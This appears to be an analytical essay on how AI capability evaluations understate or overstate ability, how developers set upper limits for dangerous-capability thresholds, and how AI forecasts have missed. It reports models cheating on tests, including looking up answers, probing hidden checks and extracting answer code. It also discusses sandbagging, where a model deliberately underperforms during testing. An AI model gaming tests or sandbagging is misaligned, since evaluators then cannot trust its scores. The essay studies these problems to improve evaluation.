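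The same test also understates ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly checks that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If all of them were impossible to solve honestly, even a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so by then the test could hardly distinguish a very good model from a perfect one. Grading errors also lowered scores on CORE-Bench, where Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95% once the team corrected them.

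Grading can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of software from SWE-bench Verified to review 296 repairs written by AI models. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that had passed the automated checks. The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had used, but after adjusting for this, METR still found the models' acceptance rate 24 points below their test scores. The scores were sound lower bounds on how often models could pass the automated checks, but not on how often they could write acceptable software. METR doesn't consider this a limit on the models' capability, because human programmers normally revise their work after feedback and the models had no chance to.

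Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. The US standards institute NIST read the records of models taking a hacking test with internet access and found that GPT-5 had looked up a published solution three times and that o3, an older OpenAI model, had done so once. NIST also describes tests by the company Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% after the testers blocked a website hosting many of the answers.

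A model's score can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes submitted unfinished work to reveal hidden checks, and once extracted hidden code with information about the expected answer. When METR counted such runs as failures, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate was too high for its test to measure reliably. Only the 11.3-hour figure is defensible as a lower bound, because the other estimate relies on cheating as evidence of skill. The 11.3-hour figure may still be too low, since the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

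### Picking the best score

Evaluators who try many set-ups to reduce the elicitation gap create a different problem. Suppose they test 20 set-ups on 100 questions, and all 20 have a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the expected best score is

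50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

This is the winner's curse applied to test scores. An ordinary 95% lower limit for a score of 59% is just above 50%, so it would be too high. At least one of the 20 set-ups will score 59% or more about 60% of the time, so the 95% limit would be wrong in most such tests. The effect is smaller if the set-ups tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

The elicitation gap makes a measured score too low, while this selection bias makes it too high. A published claim of "at least 59%" would be true, but only by luck, if an untested set-up could have reached 70%, and false if 50% is the best any set-up within the budget can achieve.

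Evaluators can correct for selecting the best set-up by calculating every set-up's lower limit at a higher confidence level. With 20 set-ups, they can be 95% sure that none of the limits is too high if they calculate each one at 99.75%. A best score of 59% then supports only a claim of "at least 45%".

Running a task several times also helps, but a strict pass rule can hide real ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two runs. With five runs, a task that the model solves 5% of the time would pass this rule only about 2% of the time, compared with 23% if one success were enough. But a task that the model solves 20% of the time would still fail the two-success rule about three times in four.

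### Fresh questions

A simpler way to correct for selection is to choose the set-up on one group of questions and measure it on another. In the example, the set-up that scored 59% would score 50% on average on new questions, because its earlier luck would not carry over. The new score still has sampling error, but it is equally likely to be too high or too low. An ordinary lower limit is then valid again, and evaluators can tighten it by using more new questions.

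New, unpublished questions also help with leaks. After Opus 4.5 passed 80% on CORE-Bench, the benchmark's team decided to open a second test, previously kept private, based on different papers. This protects against a scaffold that happens to suit the original papers, but it protects less well against leaks, because the new papers are public and a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, although these are expensive. For software repair, OpenAI has switched to the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer leaks and no model that could reproduce a complete official solution.

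New questions don't fix lenient grading, and a model that can find the hidden checks for old tasks can probably find them for new ones. To deal with these problems, evaluators have to read what the model did and have people review some of its work. They also need a continuing supply of new questions, because if they use the results of a fresh test to choose the next scaffold, the best score on that test will be biased upward as well.

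## How an upper limit on a model's capability can be estimated

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and the best set-up its testers find completes 20%. Even after every correction for luck and leaked answers, the score shows only that the model can complete at least 20%. A developer that releases the model because 20% is less than 50% is assuming an upper limit of no more than 50%, even if it hasn't stated one. Estimating that limit requires further assumptions about the people who will use the model and how much elicitation will improve.

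### Testers who stand in for attackers

The most direct approach is to hire testers who are at least as capable as the users who worry the developer. If a hundred full-time contractors with plenty of computing power can't get a model to do something dangerous, a lone attacker with less skill and less time probably can't either. The testers' budget must be at least the attackers' budget B, and the testers must find a set-up about as good as the best one available at that budget.

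The second condition is harder to check, partly because there may be many attackers. If each of 1,000 attackers independently has one chance in 1,000 of hitting on a method that the testers missed, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Testers who are better than any single attacker can therefore still be worse than all the attackers combined, especially if the attackers share what they find.

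Elicitation methods also improve after the test. A developer can repeat the test whenever researchers publish better methods, since lone attackers mostly rely on the same publications. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it after a bad result. Once the developer releases the model's parameters, nobody can recall them, so the limit has to account for methods that don't exist yet.

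Strong testers can also fail because the model holds back. It may have learned to refuse dangerous requests, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Testers usually deal with refusals by using a *helpful-only* version of the model, without safeguards. The training that produces this version should remove holding back that occurs on many tasks, but it may miss holding back that occurs on only a few. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five chosen at random and measure it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that the training doesn't include that task.

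Such training also depends on graders who can tell the model's best work from a weaker answer, because otherwise they can't reliably reward the best work. Human demonstrations have a similar weakness, because a model that copies them may do worse than one that uses methods no person would choose.

### Tasks that nobody tested

Testers can't ask a model to help build a real weapon, so they test partial or easier tasks and extrapolate. In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) proves that for a fixed, finite list of tasks and a fixed budget, testers can enclose a system's capability between two bounds. They build the inner bound from what they have got the system to do, and calculate the outer bound from its best performance on a series of probes. With enough probes, the bounds can be very close. But the outer bound is valid only if the testers know that their result on each probe is within a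 stated distance of the best possible. Testers can use the theorem to extend a known elicitation gap to new tasks, but they still have to find out how large the gap is.

For open-ended use, Liu's result is more pessimistic. Suppose each task has two possible responses, 60% of requests fall on the 1,000 most common tasks, and testers measure the system's behavior on all 1,000 exactly. If its behavior on one task is unrelated to its behavior on another, their best reconstruction can still be wrong by half of the remaining 40%, or 20 percentage points on average. If no task comes up twice, the possible error stays at 50 points, the same as guessing at random, however many tests they run. Real models behave similarly on similar tasks, so this worst case is far too pessimistic as a prediction. But any upper limit for open-ended use relies on that similarity, so testers need evidence for it.

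### Past gains as a reference class

Testers can look at how much earlier models' scores rose after release, as in reference class forecasting for project costs, instead of arguing that their own elicitation was good enough. For each earlier model, they would compare the score at release with the best score anyone later obtained from that model, and then apply those gains to the new model's score.

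It is simplest to express the gains in *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds can't push a score above 100%, whereas multiplying the score itself could. Suppose later elicitation multiplied the odds of five earlier models by 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. The projections for the new model are:

| Past gain in odds | New odds | Projected score |
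|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 6 | 1.50 | 60% |

The middle case suggests that better elicitation would bring the model to about 33%. The danger threshold of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, so the model exceeds it if its gain is more than 4. Only one of the five past gains was that large. If the new model is comparable, then by the ranking argument used for project costs, the chance of a gain above 4 is between one in six and one in three.

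Five cases give very little information about anything rarer. The chance of beating the largest past gain is one in six, so 60% is only about an 83% upper limit. To get a 95% limit by ranking alone, the testers would need 19 past models. With five, they have to assume a shape for the distribution. If gains are lognormal, the natural logarithms of the five have a mean of 0.834 and a standard deviation of 0.636, and the 95% upper limit for the next one is

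0.834 + 2.13 × 0.636 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 2.32

The 2.13 comes from the t-distribution. Together with the square root, it allows for having only five cases. The limit corresponds to a gain of e^2.32, or about 10, and a projected score of 72%. It depends heavily on the most extreme case:

| Largest past gain | Score projected from the median gain | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| left out | 30% | 56% |
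| 6 | 33% | 72% |
| 12 | 33% | 85% |

Changing the scaffold can multiply a model's odds of completing a task by more than 10. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites a comparison in which the same model completed between about 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. The odds were about 16 times higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, but competent testers would rarely use the worst.

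The reference class can also be biased. Researchers are more likely to publish a method that raises scores a lot, which makes past gains look too large. Recorded gains can also be too small, because each is only the largest so far and somebody may still get more out of the old model. This right-censoring is probably worse for recent models, which people have had less time to work on.

### Acting on the upper end

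Some researchers who design these tests want evaluators to forecast a whole distribution, for instance of what a model could do if a motivated group spent $1 million on elicitation four years from now. The developer would treat the model differently if the 95% upper limit crossed the danger threshold. In the example, the upper limit of 72% is above the 50% threshold, so the developer would add safeguards even though the middle projection is 33%.

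Under this proposal, evaluators would record how much money, labor and computing power they had used, measure how scores rose with effort, and predict what ten or a hundred times as much would achieve. Suppose a score rose from 12% to 16% to 20% as spending went from $10,000 to $100,000 to $1 million. Extending the trend gives 24% at $10 million. This prediction doesn't account for methods nobody has invented yet, which may bring the largest gains, and the proposal doesn't try to prove that no such method could work.

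Critics doubt that testing a model from the outside can support anything firmer than experts' informal judgment. Evaluators could best answer them by publishing many 95% upper limits and checking how often later results exceed them. Frequent violations would be clearer evidence than a lack of violations, because people may not have tried very hard to get more out of the models.

A *safety margin* applies the same reasoning in reverse. The developer keeps the danger threshold at 50% but acts at a lower measured score. To allow for a tenfold gain in odds, it must act when the measured odds reach 0.1, a score of about 9%. If models' odds could also double between tests, it must act at about 5%.

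With such a margin, most models that set off the alarm would be well below the real threshold. The typical gain in the fitted distribution is only about 2.3, so a model that scores 9% would typically reach about 19% with better elicitation. The developer can justify a smaller margin by eliciting more thoroughly, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

### What developers do now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have voluntary frameworks that tie safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic's recent documents show two different ways of handling a missing upper limit on a model's capability.

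Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of potentially catastrophic weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

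Anthropic doesn't rely on an upper limit for CB-1. The company considers it difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes, and "conservatively" treats its recent models as if they did. It took a similar approach the year before with Claude Opus 4, which it released under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to the model's *System card* (2025). This is a sensible response to a lower bound, because a developer that applies the safeguards anyway doesn't need to know exactly how capable the model is, though its users have more requests blocked.

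Concluding that a model falls short of the CB-2 threshold requires an upper limit on its capability. Anthropic concludes this about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. If capability means the best help users can get from a model, the highest ratings matter more than the median, although a high rating may also come from a generous rater.

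In another exercise, biologists worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. A well-funded weapons team could work for months rather than 16 hours. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on whether attackers with more time could work around the weaknesses it observed, which included a lack of original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

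The final model also sometimes refused the tasks, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version. That version occasionally refused or underperformed too, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 decision, points out that it depends on labor-intensive tests with people. Such tests are slow to repeat when elicitation improves.

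Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also treated that model as below CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Arguing by comparison saves work, but any error in the first judgment carries over to the second. Outside testing adds only limited assurance. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, used five tasks to assess its effect on AI research, and states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

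In both documents, Anthropic uses "safety margin" to describe its filters against hacking requests, which block some harmless uses while the company works to make them more accurate. It does not use the phrase for a gap between a test score and a capability threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, notes that the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk.

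Overall judgments can take more evidence into account, but outsiders find them harder to check. In November, Anthropic again placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher result would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Unless Anthropic says how many days would be too many, nobody can tell how close that increase brought the model to the threshold.

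Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its AI research threshold for two reasons, one being that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR has since estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, just short of doubling, and potentially up to 3. A developer that acted on the upper end of that range would treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic did not do so for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz objects. METR's estimate concerns a different, internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

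### Reading a trial that finds no effect

Some tests measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

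The trial did not detect a benefit from AI (p = 0.76), but it does not rule out a large one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 17%. Whether a dangerous effect can be ruled out therefore depends on the upper end of the interval, not on the p-value.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need at least 250 people in each group.

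Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. More people in the AI group than in the internet group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

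The upper limit of 2.62 is useful because it comes from real people working in a real laboratory. But it depends on how skilled the participants were at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. It also depends on the models of summer 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer using the trial to judge Mythos 5.2 has to raise the limit to allow for more than a year of progress, and the trial doesn't show by how much.

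The estimate also depends on the type of task. Scale Labs reports that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI consistently outperformed novices limited to internet searches, and beat trained experts on several tests. An upper limit estimated from laboratory tasks would be too low for an attacker whose main difficulty was planning, and one estimated from computer tasks could be too high for an attacker who had never grown cells.

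### A lower bound or a range?

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose how they elicited it. Measuring a lower bound requires fewer assumptions than forecasting, and the disclosure lets other testers see which methods nobody has tried. A lower bound also avoids the false reassurance of an upper limit that is too low. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose such a limit, and outsiders may need years to prove it wrong.

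Disclosing the set-up is worthwhile. In one of the paper's experiments, a system built around a very small model found all nine flaws the researchers had planted in a program. Without the system's hand-built components, the same model could not trigger any of them. A score reported without the set-up would have misled readers about either the model or the system.

But a lower bound can't settle whether to release a model, because "at least 20%" is compatible with both releasing it and restricting access to it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* acknowledges that the elicitation gap is also the best argument for restricting access, since a developer that doesn't know what others will elicit has good reason to be cautious. Whoever decides will have some upper limit in mind, and if they don't publish it, nobody can criticize it or compare it with later results.

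Developers could publish the measurement and the forecast separately. In the example, a developer could report that its best set-up completed 20% of the tasks and that, based on five earlier models, it expects later elicitation to reach about 33%, with a 95% upper limit of 72%. Readers who distrust a forecast based on five models can still use the measurement. Whoever decides about the release can see that leaving out a single past model would lower the limit to 56%, which is still above the danger threshold.

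## Which way forecasts of AI progress have missed

An upper limit on what a model could do depends partly on a forecast of how much better methods will improve it. Whether such forecasts tend to miss in one direction depends on whether they predict a score on a *benchmark* (a standard test) by some date, the date of a broad milestone such as human-level AI, or a model's effect on people's work. A positive error, where the actual value is higher or later than forecast, means progress was faster than expected if the forecast was of a score, but slower if it was of a milestone's date.

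### Benchmark scores

The best-known miss comes from a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group started in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, gave probability distributions for the best score that any model would reach on four benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their first forecasts with the results:

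| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Place in the forecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | far above it |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | 68% | above it |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher | inside |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower | inside |

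The MATH miss was partly bad luck. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts resolved, so the error would have been much smaller if they had resolved a day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. But neither factor explains the miss by Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters whom Steinhardt paid separately. They could draw any distribution they liked, and they had put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

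A year later, Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, though the MATH result fell inside their range. In total, three of the six outcomes they forecast were above the range and none were below. If these were 90% ranges with a 5% chance of a miss on each side, three or more misses above would happen about one time in 450. That figure assumes independent errors, but the same advances in language models drove both the MATH and MMLU results, so the evidence is weaker than 1 in 450.

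Other forecasters had corrected the problem by then. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) found that the 2023 results landed at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Both had moved their whole distributions up after the 2022 surprise, and the 2023 results fell on both sides of their medians.

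A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting all sorts of events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
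| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Only the Olympiad result would have fallen outside a 90% range, and only for the superforecasters. But all four surprises were in the same direction. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures. They were not independent, but even if one advance had caused all four, the joint chance could be no higher than the superforecasters' smallest figure, 2.3%. For the experts that limit is 8.6%, so the case against their forecasts is much weaker.

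The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So the forecasters didn't simply underrate new technology. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

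Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low for computer use (60% against 72.6%) and hacking (62% against 82%).

Forecasts of AI progress were too low again in 2026. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon any model would reach on software tasks by the end of the year at 50% reliability, with 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 at the 80th. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In April and May, experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast that AI could complete 3.4-hour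 software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Forecasters who expect very rapid progress have erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% that summer. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the actual figure at about 75%. Another commenter read the scenario's chart as showing that AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. That task length is more than twice what the panel's survey gave as the record the following April. An older analysis of Metaculus's AI questions also found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

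Large panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, but not reliably enough that every forecaster should add the same correction. The skew in possible errors is more dependable. A record score can't fall, so the forecasters who predicted 12.7% on MATH when the record was 6.9% could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

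A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they solve nearly all of it. METR therefore reports time horizons, which have no maximum. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. They run the model on each task six times and fit a curve for the chance of success:

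P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h/4^(1/β)

For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.81. By the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks, so a model can succeed at some tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, since AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes.

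The intervals around recent horizons are lopsided. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes this to a lack of tasks that the model can't do. METR had only 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

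Suppose a better model solved all 19 tasks on the first attempt. We could say with 95% confidence that its success rate on such tasks is at least 85%, because a model with an 85% success rate would solve all 19 only about 5% of the time (0.85^19). But the results would fit a horizon of 50 hours as well as one of 5,000 hours. Once a test has no harder questions, repeated success puts no upper bound on a model's best performance, and repeated failure doesn't either.

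METR has responded by adding longer tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But models are improving faster than METR can add tasks. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that collecting even an incomplete set of human completion times for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

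Measurement limits also make forecasts harder to judge. Cotra's central forecast of 24 hours is above the range METR can measure. If the best model's true horizon is 30 hours at the end of the year, METR may not be able to distinguish that from 100 hours, even though 30 is inside Cotra's original range and 100 is far above it.

### Trends through lower bounds

Each measured horizon is also a lower bound in the sense used for other tests, since a better scaffold might have lengthened it. Forecasters nevertheless fit trends to these figures. Let H be the longest horizon that good elicitation could obtain from the best model at a given time, and k the share of it that the test captures. The measured horizon is k × H, so

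log(measured) = log H + log k

If k never changes, log k is a constant. The fitted line is too low, but it has the right slope. If k changes over time, the slope is wrong too. Here are three ways of measuring a true horizon that doubles every six months, in hours:

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Trend's forecast for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
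| Test always captures half | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Share captured rises from an eighth to all | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Share captured falls from all to about a third | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 |

In the third row, every measurement is a correct lower bound, but the trend's forecast is twice the true value. Elicitation was improving, so measured capability rose faster than the models' actual capability, and the forecast extrapolated the faster rate. Extrapolating from lower bounds can therefore overestimate future capability.

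A constant gap does less harm. If the test captures a fixed fraction k of the true horizon, the forecast date for any threshold is late by log₂(1/k) doubling times. For example, a test that captures half the true horizon makes the forecast one doubling time late.

Some of the errors in METR's data seem roughly constant. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short relative to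 the rest, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

Other gaps probably do change. AISI found that raising the token limit lengthened horizons from about 2 hours to about 14. This suggests that a fixed limit holds back strong models more than weak ones, because strong models are the ones attempting long tasks. A forecaster who relied on tests with the old limit would think progress had slowed when it hadn't.

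Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range could make later progress look easier than it is.

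The growth rate matters most for distant forecasts. In March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports METR's projection that AI would complete one-month tasks (167 hours of work) half the time between late 2028 and early 2031. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours takes 7.4 more doublings, or about 52 months at the old rate, which gives mid-2029. At that rate, an error of 2.3 times in the level would move the date by only about eight months. But *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the January 2026 data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which would bring the date forward to spring 2027. The same analysis forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so both dates are uncertain.

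### Milestones that have not arrived

Early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965, Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

Some recent milestones came early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. If the chance were the same in each year until a solution came, the experts'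 forecast would imply a probability of only about 6% for the first year.

The incomplete record of AI milestones favors the conclusion that they now arrive earlier than forecast. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within ten. After five years, about two have arrived, both at least five years before the forecaster's median date. The forecast errors for the other eight are not yet known. An analyst who scores only the two arrivals will find a strong bias toward late forecasts where none exists. It is fairer to compare the number of arrivals with the number the forecasts implied, which here is also two.

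This problem lasts for years in long forecasting tournaments. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 of 111 questions commissioned in 2019 had been resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The early promises are selected in the opposite way. Their deadlines have passed, and people still quote them because they failed.

Forecasts of human-level AI can't yet be checked for error, so only current opinion is available. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In its June 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25%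 chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' two answers, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on AGI arriving this century reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The full forecast has a lower end but no stated upper end, because it includes a 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

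Forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that three researchers associated with *AI 2027* moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. If every revision had moved the dates earlier, readers could reasonably have expected the next one to do the same, and the forecasters should already have made it.

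### Effects on people's work

A model can do well on a benchmark and still be of little use at work. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of almost 40%. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

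METR continued collecting data and reported the results in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers kept the tasks where AI helped most out of the experiment to avoid having to do them without it. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps programmers now, though it is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

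At least one forecast of how much AI would speed up work at AI companies has been too low. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's progress, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If AI caused just over half of the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.45 times, above Greenblatt's range. At the lower end of METR's interval, the same share would give about 1.25 times, within his range.

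Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. That figure describes individual work rather than the company's progress, and faster programming doesn't help much if the next experiment has to wait for computing power. The 2025 trial is also a reason to discount self-reported speed-ups heavily.

Forecasts that apply benchmark results to ordinary work have been too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal work, and argues that the gap is widening.

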